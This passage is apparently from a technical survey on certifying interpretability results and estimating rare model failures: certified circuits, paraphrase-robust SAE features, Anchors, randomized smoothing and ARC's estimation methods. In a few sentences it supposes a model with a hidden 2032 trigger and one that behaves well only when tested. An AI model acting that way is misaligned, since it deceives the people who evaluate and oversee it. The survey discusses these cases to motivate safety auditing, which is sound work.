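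| Model | Components | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuits that were robust | Certified circuit: size | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

Sizes and times are averages per circuit. Sampling took less than a second. The certified circuits, which are all robust by construction, were only slightly larger than the sampled ones and had most of the same components. On MNIST, a certified circuit had about four neurons that the sampled circuit lacked and was missing about one that the sampled circuit had. Sampling therefore found most of the right components but missed a few that mattered only for nearby images.

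The sampled circuits had little chance of being robust, since the method used only three images and no inputs near them. A quick search for counterexamples near each image might have caught many of the failures with much less computation, but the experiment did not include one. The failure criterion is also strict. For the three classifiers, a circuit fails if its score for the correct class differs from the model's by more than 2 (or 5 for traffic signs), even if it still picks the right class. Hadad and colleagues also tried a looser test on MNIST, in which a circuit had to keep at least half of the original margin over the runner-up class. Under that test, 73% of sampled circuits were robust, with an average of only 5 neurons, compared with 12 for the certified circuits.

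Patching gave similar results. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean patching were patching-robust, depending on the model. These figures exclude checks that timed out, which were 31% of the total on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the certified circuits had 17 neurons, compared with 19 or 20 for the others. A likely reason is that activations from similar images disturb the model less than zeros or averages do.

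Certified circuits grow as the requirements get stricter. The proofs still hold, but a circuit explains little when it contains nearly the whole network. On MNIST, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average size of a certified circuit to 29 of the network's 34 neurons. On CIFAR-10, circuits that were patching-robust to within 0.1 needed 66 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes each to find.

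### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A circuit is also of limited use if nobody can tell what its components do. Many neurons in language models seem to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a replacement network whose features are easier to label.

A transformer processes text in a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately and contains the neurons. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token. A sparse autoencoder takes this list, h, and learns to reproduce it by way of a much wider layer:

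SAE(h) = W_dec · φ(W_enc · h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h

The W's are tables of weights, the b's are constants, and φ is a function such as ReLU. Training keeps most features in the wide layer at zero for any given input. A transcoder has the same form but learns to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input.

In GPT-2, for example, h has 768 numbers and the autoencoder has 24,576 features. About 74 of those features were active at a time in Ladner and Althoff's tests. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the text that activates it.

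Ladner and Althoff cite earlier work that gives reasons to doubt these features. It found that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features, and that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights get similar interpretability scores to those trained on real models. Their own concern is that an auditor who relies on the features could miss a reworded dangerous request.

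### How paraphrases change the features

Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia and picked the word in each with the most dictionary meanings. They compared the 20 most active features at that word before and after three kinds of paraphrase: replacing one earlier word with a synonym, replacing all the earlier content words with synonyms, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An overlap of 0.27 means the lists share 8 or 9 of their 20 features, and 0.05 means they share about 2.

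| Model and replacement network | One synonym: worst layer | One synonym: average | Full rephrasing: worst layer | Full rephrasing: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
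| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

These figures are upper limits, because a better search might find a lower overlap. Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activations for all the paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box that contained them, and searched that box for the point with the lowest overlap. The figures come from points in the box, not directly from real sentences, and parts of the box may correspond to no sentence.

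Their main example has the same weakness. It uses a request to "culture a sample using laboratory equipment", with paraphrases as slight as replacing "someone" with "somebody". In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight most active features for the word "culture" originally related to biology, and the search found a point in the box where all four had dropped out of the top eight. This shows that the features are fragile near the sentence, but not that an attacker could write a paraphrase with this effect. The test also uses words with many meanings, which makes it harder than ordinary text would be.

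### Certifying a replacement network

Stable features alone would not make a replacement network trustworthy. One whose features never changed would have a perfect overlap and reveal nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure how far the network's output can be from what it is supposed to reproduce. An autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on a region H if

|hᵢ − SAE(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ for every h in H and every position i

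For a transcoder, the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder replace h and SAE(h). As in the siamese encoding, the two computations become one network that outputs the difference between them. The verifier, CORA, searches for the smallest upper bound δ it can prove on this difference. A separate search for cases where the difference is large gives a lower bound, so the true worst-case difference lies between the two bounds.

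The wide layer would slow this down, but it has only one nonlinear step. Ladner and Althoff bound that step, then merge the weights on either side of it into a single table. In GPT-2, this cuts the time and memory for this part by a factor of 32. A typical check of one sentence at one layer took 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the verifier proved a δ below 1, which is about as much as the residual stream changes between paraphrases. The proven δ was much larger at later layers. The lower limits rose as well, so the looseness of the verifier's bounds cannot be the only reason. The other models showed the same pattern, but with wider gaps between the upper and lower limits. Some of their replacement networks switch features on and off abruptly, which makes tight bounds harder to prove.

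Retraining the autoencoder can lower its certified δ. Verification-aware training penalizes the size of the set of errors that the verifier computes. At layer 6 of GPT-2, it cut the certified δ by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14.

Even so, the typical certified δ after retraining was about 50, while the box usually extended no more than 0.69 from the original activations in any direction. Ladner and Althoff also tested boxes of equal width in every direction. Retraining reduced the certified δ from 320 to 95 when the box extended by 0.1, but raised it from 11 to 30 when the box extended by only 0.01. Retraining seems to have made the autoencoder less accurate close to the original sentence while reducing its errors further away.

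Retraining also did little to keep the same features active. Only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box. A feature counts only if fewer than 20 others can match its lowest value anywhere in the box. The true number may be higher, because the other features may not reach their highest values at the point where this feature is lowest.

### What the certificates cover

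GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, a faithful interpretation should change too, just as the loan model's gradient changes when debt passes 0.5. A low overlap can therefore come from a change in GPT-2's computation as well as from errors in the replacement network. A large δ is better evidence of such errors, because it measures how badly the network copies the model at the same point. Comparing the overlap for paraphrases that change the prediction with the overlap for those that don't would help to separate the two causes.

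The certificate is also limited to one region of activations at one layer. Ladner and Althoff draw a separate box at each layer around the activations they recorded there, because the bounds would become too loose if they started with a set of sentences and computed everything it could produce at later layers. The certificate covers every activation in the box, but a paraphrase that nobody recorded may fall outside it.

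To cover the whole model, they propose certifying each block separately and then proving that all of each block's possible outputs lie within the next block's box. The boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Enlarging them would greatly weaken the guarantee. With boxes of equal width, extending them by 0.5 instead of 0.1 raised the retrained autoencoder's certified δ from 95 to about 18,000.

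Even if δ were small, the features might not include everything an auditor needs. Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement network with too few features may lack one for a particular danger, which would then go unnoticed.

### Whether replacement networks are needed

If people could read a model's own neurons, they would not need a replacement network, or have to certify how closely it matches the model. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because so many seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but several studies in 2026 challenged that view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons.

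In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper studies the language model Qwen3-32B and counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Of the units counted this way, roughly 90% have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

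Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and argues that many apparent mixtures are related concepts that a neuron learned one after another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single function.

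Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output, as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to both a password-cracking tool and a book of the Bible. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

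Even when neurons are readable, there may be too many to follow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reported that neurons are sparse as well as easy to describe. They kept only the most active 7.8% of the relevant neurons in one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

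Other researchers doubt that the outlook has changed much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also gives an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. This figure does not necessarily conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what most neurons respond to is much easier than knowing how they work together to produce an answer.

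Building circuits from neurons would avoid the error that a replacement network introduces, but someone would still have to prove that the circuits hold when the input changes. Hadad and colleagues proved this for a digit classifier with 34 neurons, far fewer than the 36,864 in the MLPs of GPT-2, which is itself small by current standards.

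## Guarantees from random sampling

Random sampling only requires running the model, so it works at any size and even when the weights are secret. Verifiers and compact proofs have to analyse a network's weights, which limits them to small networks or small regions. A guarantee from sampling holds with high probability, not certainty, and usually covers only the distribution the samples came from.

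### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs from some distribution. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. This is why 300 approvals near the loan applicant supported a limit of 1%. A limit of one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and a single failure among them would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million.

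Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% takes a little over twice as many trials, while each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes ten times as many.

This limit doesn't depend on the size of the model, but it does depend on how testers choose and judge the trials. Three million questions generated from a thousand templates are not three million independent trials. If an automated grader misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

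### Anchors

A failure rate for all inputs reveals little about any one decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, used sampling to find simple rules that explain single predictions. For a film review that a model rates as positive, the rule might be that the words "not" and "bad" both appear. Two numbers describe a rule A that holds for the input x:

precision = P(f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z)

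coverage = P(A holds for z)

Here f is the model and z is a random input from a distribution the analyst chooses. A rule is an anchor if, with high probability, its precision is at least some threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95.

If the three features in the loan model are spread evenly, the rule "debt is at most 0.5" has coverage of 0.5. Its precision for approvals is 0.75, because a quarter of the people it covers have too little income to qualify. Adding "income is at least 0.25" raises precision to about 0.98 and lowers coverage to 0.375.

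The search for an anchor builds rules up one condition at a time:

1. Start with an empty rule, which covers every input.
2. Create candidates by adding one more condition that x satisfies.
3. Run the model on random inputs that satisfy each candidate, concentrating on the candidates that are hardest to rank, and keep the ten with the highest precision.
4. Repeat from step 2. Of all the rules that pass the threshold, return the one with the largest coverage.

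A rule that fixes every feature always passes, so the search can always return a rule. Predictions near a decision boundary tend to need long rules. When a model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, in a dataset with twelve features. Such a rule applies to hardly anyone else, but its length is a sign that the prediction is fragile.

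Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tabular datasets with three types of model. On average, the rules were right for 93% to 99.7% of the new cases they covered, but they covered only 1% to 29% of cases. In a user study, 26 machine learning students predicted a model's outputs after seeing one explanation and could answer "I don't know". Across four tasks, their predictions were 93% to 100% correct with anchors and 58% to 98% with LIME. They also attempted fewer predictions with anchors, which suggests they could tell when a rule did not apply.

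### Exact checks on anchors

The loan rule with two conditions passes the 0.95 threshold, yet the lender refuses someone with an income of 0.25, a debt of 0.3 and no credit history. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) used a logic solver to look for such counterexamples for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*.

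In one example, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor was that it had no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset also fits that description, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The solver found six features, including a tail and no legs, that do guarantee "reptile".

The table gives results for five datasets. The last column gives the average size of the sufficient feature sets that the solver produced by repairing or shortening the anchors.

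| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | Features in an anchor | Features in a sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

An anchor may be wrong up to 5% of the time, so Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues estimated anchors' actual precision in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They translated small networks with binary weights into logical formulas and used a program to count the formulas' solutions approximately. The Anchors method's own estimates of precision averaged about 0.99. The precision calculated from the counts differed from those estimates by an average of 0.13 on the lending data, 0.25 on recidivism and 0.34 on income. When they counted only inputs that shared at least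 half of their remaining features with the original, the gaps shrank to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

Part of the gap probably comes from a difference in distribution. For tabular data, Anchors fills in the free features from rows of a real dataset, while the counts weight every combination of values equally, including rare ones. Both figures are correct, but they are guarantees about different populations. The loan rule's precision also depends on the distribution. If no applicant had a credit history, it would fall from 98% to 93%, below the threshold, even if the model stayed the same.

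Anchors also has practical drawbacks. The Alan Turing Institute notes that it needs extensive sampling and requires analysts to divide continuous features such as income into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. Researchers still use it for comparison. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), for example, compares it with two methods that produce provably sufficient explanations.

### Randomized smoothing

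Sampling can also support a claim about every input in a region, including inputs that an attacker chooses, if one is willing to change the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each, and returns the most common answer. If f gives the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g gives the same answer at every point within a distance

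R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

of x. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The distance is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) one.

With two classes, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Among all classifiers with the same p_A at x, the one that loses its majority fastest as x moves has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. After a move of length d, it returns the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier does at least as well, so the proof needs no assumptions about f. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

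With noise of σ = 0.1, the loan applicant at (0.8, 0.4, 0.5) is still approved about 98.9% of the time, which gives a radius of 0.230. This calculation allows noise to push a feature slightly outside its range. In practice, the approval probability p_A is unknown and has to be bounded by sampling. At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 noisy copies would typically certify a radius of about 0.195, and 100,000 copies about 0.227.

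This certificate covers only the smoothed model, which sometimes decides differently from the original. An applicant with an income of 0.35, a debt of 0.5 and no credit history scores 0.05, so the original model approves the loan. Noise pushes the debt into the penalty zone about half the time, and the original model approves only about 41% of the noisy copies, so the smoothed model refuses the loan.

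On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. A radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by about 8 levels out of 255. One smoothed network was correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49% of images, and its ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3, the best network was correct and certified on 12% of images, and its ordinary accuracy was 44%. Each certificate took 110 seconds. At the time, no other method had certified networks on full-size ImageNet images.

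Certifying a large radius takes many samples, as does showing that failures are rare. Even if the model classifies all 100,000 copies the same way, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. More noise increases the radius but makes the images harder to classify. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), ordinary Gaussian noise certifies only round regions, and researchers have developed other kinds of noise for other shapes.

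### Stable attributions

Smoothing can also test explanations. Many attribution methods select the highest-scoring features, such as the top quarter of the patches in an image. If those features explain the prediction, revealing a few more features should not change it. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) describes an image classifier that recognised a goldfish from the patches SHAP had selected, but predicted an axolotl when one more patch was revealed.

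Checking every possible addition takes too long, because the number of combinations doubles with each hidden feature. Xue and colleagues instead smooth the model by randomly dropping features. Each feature survives with probability λ, and the smoothed model averages the outputs over many random selections. Since it sees any given feature only a fraction λ of the time, revealing one more feature can change each class probability by at most λ. In the worst case, the top class loses λ and the runner-up gains λ, so the prediction is safe for any number of added features below

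r = (p_A − p_B)/(2λ)

where p_A and p_B are now the smoothed model's two highest class probabilities. Ordinary additive noise is unsuitable here, because it can give hidden features non-zero values and so leak information about them.

This guarantee covers every possible addition of up to r features, but r is small. The gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so r is at most 1/(2λ). With λ = 1/4, r is at most 2, and the model has to classify images with three quarters of their features missing.

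*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, by a team that includes Xue and Wong, replaces this with a weaker property that needs no smoothing. Soft stability is measured by the stability rate:

τ_r = P(the prediction stays the same after a random addition of up to r features)

All sets of up to r extra features are equally likely. To estimate τ_r to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, one needs

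N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

random additions. With ε and δ both at 0.1, 150 runs are enough, whatever the size of the model or the number of features. An accuracy of 0.01 would take about 15,000.

The method also has a sampled version of hard stability, the property that no addition changes the prediction. If N ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε) random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, then with confidence 1 − δ at most a fraction ε of additions would change it. This is another form of the 3/n rule. The guarantee is weaker than hard stability because it allows exceptions.

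The experiments covered three image classifiers on 2,000 ImageNet images, each divided into 196 patches, and the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets. Explanations consisted of the top 25% of patches or tokens. On images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them beat a random selection. On tweets, the methods were harder to tell apart. Mild smoothing, which keeps at least half the features on average, generally raised stability with little loss of accuracy.

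The research group's blog, DebugML, describes the new guarantees as "orders of magnitude greater" than earlier ones. They cover many more added features, partly because they are weaker. Suppose that adding one particular patch always changes the prediction, as in the goldfish example. With 147 hidden patches, only about 2% of the possible additions of up to three patches include that patch, so the stability rate could be 98%. An estimate from 150 samples, with its margin of error of 0.1, could not distinguish this from perfect stability.

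Both kinds of stability also involve revealing hidden features only at their actual values. For the loan applicant, income alone is a perfectly stable explanation because adding the actual debt of 0.4 and credit history of 0.5 does not change the approval. However, income alone is not a sufficient feature set.

### Attackers and very rare failures

Random tests can miss inputs that an attacker would find. Tests within 0.2 of the loan applicant often miss the few refusals there, but an attacker who moves every feature as far as possible in the unfavourable direction finds one on the first try. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees* describes its certificates as "statistical rather than robustly adversarial" and notes that they may not be enough in some high-stakes settings. Randomized smoothing does cover attacks, but only within the certified radius and for the smoothed model.

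Rare failures matter at scale even without an attacker. A system that handles a billion requests a day and fails on one in a million will fail about a thousand times a day. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once a day on average would take three billion trials without a failure, all drawn from the same mix of requests that users send. For failures this rare, researchers have begun to estimate the rate from the model's weights instead.

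## Estimating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, wants to estimate from a model's weights how often the model will do something rare and harmful. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests might never trigger such a failure, yet it could become common once the model is in use.

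ARC looks for estimates rather than proofs. An estimate can assume that unrelated errors mostly cancel, whereas a proof has to allow for small errors all reinforcing each other. The estimate may therefore be much closer to the truth, but no theorem limits how wrong it can be for a particular model.

*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center, shows how much sampling this could avoid. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million runs, while observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions share a cause, the true probability could be as high as one in a million.

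### From one neuron to three

The calculation is exact for a single neuron. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 3·x1 + 4·x2), where x1 and x2 are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sum is then also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. The chance that the sum exceeds 20, which is four standard deviations above the mean, is about 3 in 100,000. Random sampling would take about 32,000 inputs, on average, to produce one such case.

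A second layer makes the problem harder. Suppose the first layer also has a neuron that computes max(0, 4·x1 − 3·x2), and a third neuron computes max(0, a1 − a2), where a1 and a2 are the outputs of the first two. The weighted sums in the first layer are independent, but a1 − a2 is not normal, because each ReLU outputs zero half the time. Treating a1 − a2 as normal, with the correct mean and variance, gives an average output of 1.65, while the true value is 1.41. The error is much worse for rare events. The output exceeds 20 for about 19 inputs in a million, but the normal approximation gives 0.6 in a million, about 30 times too low.

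The normal approximation is more accurate for wide networks, because a sum of many independent terms is close to normal. If the last neuron combined 100 independent pairs like this one, the approximation would overstate the average output by only about 0.05%.

### Low probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for making such estimates on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random text, such as hexadecimal strings or Spanish words. The rare event was that the model would score a chosen token, out of a vocabulary of 48,262, highest as the next token. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could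 run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, where the event is common, and then corrects for the change. For the single neuron above, one could draw inputs centred on (2.4, 3.2), where the weighted sum is 20. About half the draws would then give a sum above 20. To estimate the true rate, one weights each of those draws by the ratio of its original probability to its new one, counts the others as zero, and averages over all the draws. A thousand draws typically give an estimate within about 7% of the true rate.

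For text, Wu and Hilton's first method makes a token more likely the more it raises the target's score on average, as measured by gradients. It treats each position in the text separately. The second method takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's activations or scores and extrapolate into its tail. The simpler one assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score is normally distributed. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the final activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and the remainder. It then recombines parts from different inputs as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real activations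 into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, enough to detect a one-in-a-billion event.

Both versions of importance sampling performed better than quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) and the normal approximation. The normal approximation was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. The gradient version of importance sampling did better on the smaller models, and the random-walk version did better on the larger ones.

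Wu and Hilton still think the other approach is worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the failure. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability. Importance sampling also adds little to efforts to improve a model, since it amounts to finding failures and training on them, which developers already do.

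The ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero. They therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that those probabilities would be unknown in practice. They repeated the test with a penalty that stays finite when an estimate is zero and needs no adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate. Importance sampling's earlier advantage therefore seems to have depended partly on the adjustment.

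Parulekar and Liu added a method that approaches the rare event in stages. For the single neuron, the chance that the sum exceeds 5 is about 16%. If it does, the chance that it also exceeds 10 is 14%. From there, the chance of exceeding 15 is 6%, and from 15 the chance of exceeding 20 is 2%. Each of these events is common enough to sample, and multiplying their probabilities gives 3 in 100,000. In a language model, the method works on the final activations. At each stage, it discards the activations furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest, and moves the copies around within a distribution fitted to real activations.

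When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates. An auditor checking a model for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer QLD. The new method also made some severe underestimates where its fitted distribution had the wrong tails.

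Predicting a single token from random text is very different from the failures people worry about, which usually involve long outputs or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to turn such behaviour into a yes-or-no event, for example by judging whether a piece of code contains bugs. The estimate would then be of how often the second model reports a failure, so it would reflect that model's mistakes.

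### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more specific goal, the matching sampling principle, which is a conjecture that a suitable estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling. For every network design, there should be an estimator that takes a network's weights and a short explanation of its structure, and that meets these conditions for any number N:

- It takes about as long as running the network on N random inputs.
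- Its mean squared error is no larger than that of averaging the N outputs, which is their variance divided by N.
- It is mechanistic.

Unlike most interpretability research, ARC's work does not require an explanation that people can read, and the explanation can be about as long as the list of weights. To prevent the explanation from just containing the answer, the full version of the principle requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network with a low average error.

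ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is that an estimator must not assume that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. Suppose a network reads n bits, a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. A sampling method would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the known structure links those 100 inputs to the others. If the network does always output 1, the explanation has to show why.

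Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by one of its researchers, applies the same rule to the parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general. It may examine randomly chosen cases but not generalise from them. QLD breaks this rule because it treats a sample of the model's activations as representative. The rule is strict because any method that extrapolates from tests would give wrong results for a model that behaves well only when tested.

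ARC believes the principle because any surprising average should have a cause that can be included in an explanation. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish this from 50%. If the explanation shows that only the first 10 bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits to get the exact answer. With time for just 512 runs, it would do only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is only that an estimator can match sampling in the worst case. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

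### Cumulant propagation

The strongest evidence for the principle so far comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied standalone multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) whose layers all have the same width (number of neurons), n. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n. The task is to estimate the average output of a given network over standard normal inputs.

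Their method, cumulant propagation, passes a description of a whole distribution through the network instead of individual inputs. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above measure how far the distribution departs from normal. The algorithm sets a maximum order K and then works forward:

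1. Start with the inputs, which all have variance 1. Every other cumulant is zero.
2. At each table of weights, update the cumulants with an exact rule. This applies the weights once to the means, twice to the covariances, three times to the third-order cumulants, and so on.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a sum of Hermite polynomials. These fit it best over the values that the neuron usually receives, given its estimated mean and variance. Use the polynomials to calculate the new cumulants up to order K, and drop the rest.
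4. Continue to the last layer and return the estimated mean of each output.

In the three-neuron network, using only the means gives an average output of 0, because a1 and a2 have the same mean. Adding their variances gives 1.65. The first correction from the fourth-order cumulants lowers this to 1.56, still some way above the true 1.41. (The third-order ones cancel.)

For wide networks, step 3 needs two refinements. Dropping the later terms of the series adds little error for the covariance between two different neurons, which typically shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's variance does not shrink, so the error there persists. Wu and colleagues therefore also expand powers of the ReLU, which makes cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once more accurate. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises part of the next order. With both refinements, the mean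 squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, whereas without them it stops falling as the width grows.

Running a network of this kind once takes time of order n², where n is the width, so sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of their algorithm takes time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers, and for errors that shrink at least as fast as 1/n² but no faster than some power of 1/n. It also assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof to cover it. The theorem bounds the average error over all random choices of weights, so the estimate for any one network could still be far off.

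### Gains and losses at width 256

The experiments used ReLU networks and measured computation by counting arithmetic operations. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues expect a wider network to restore the advantage, but they do not know whether any such method can match sampling in very deep or narrow networks. In actual running time, the algorithms were often slower than sampling because nobody had seriously optimised them for hardware.

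To study rare events, Wu and colleagues took networks with 4 hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeded 3. They gave cumulant propagation, with K = 3, about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, or roughly 2 in a million. It continued to outperform every other method tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

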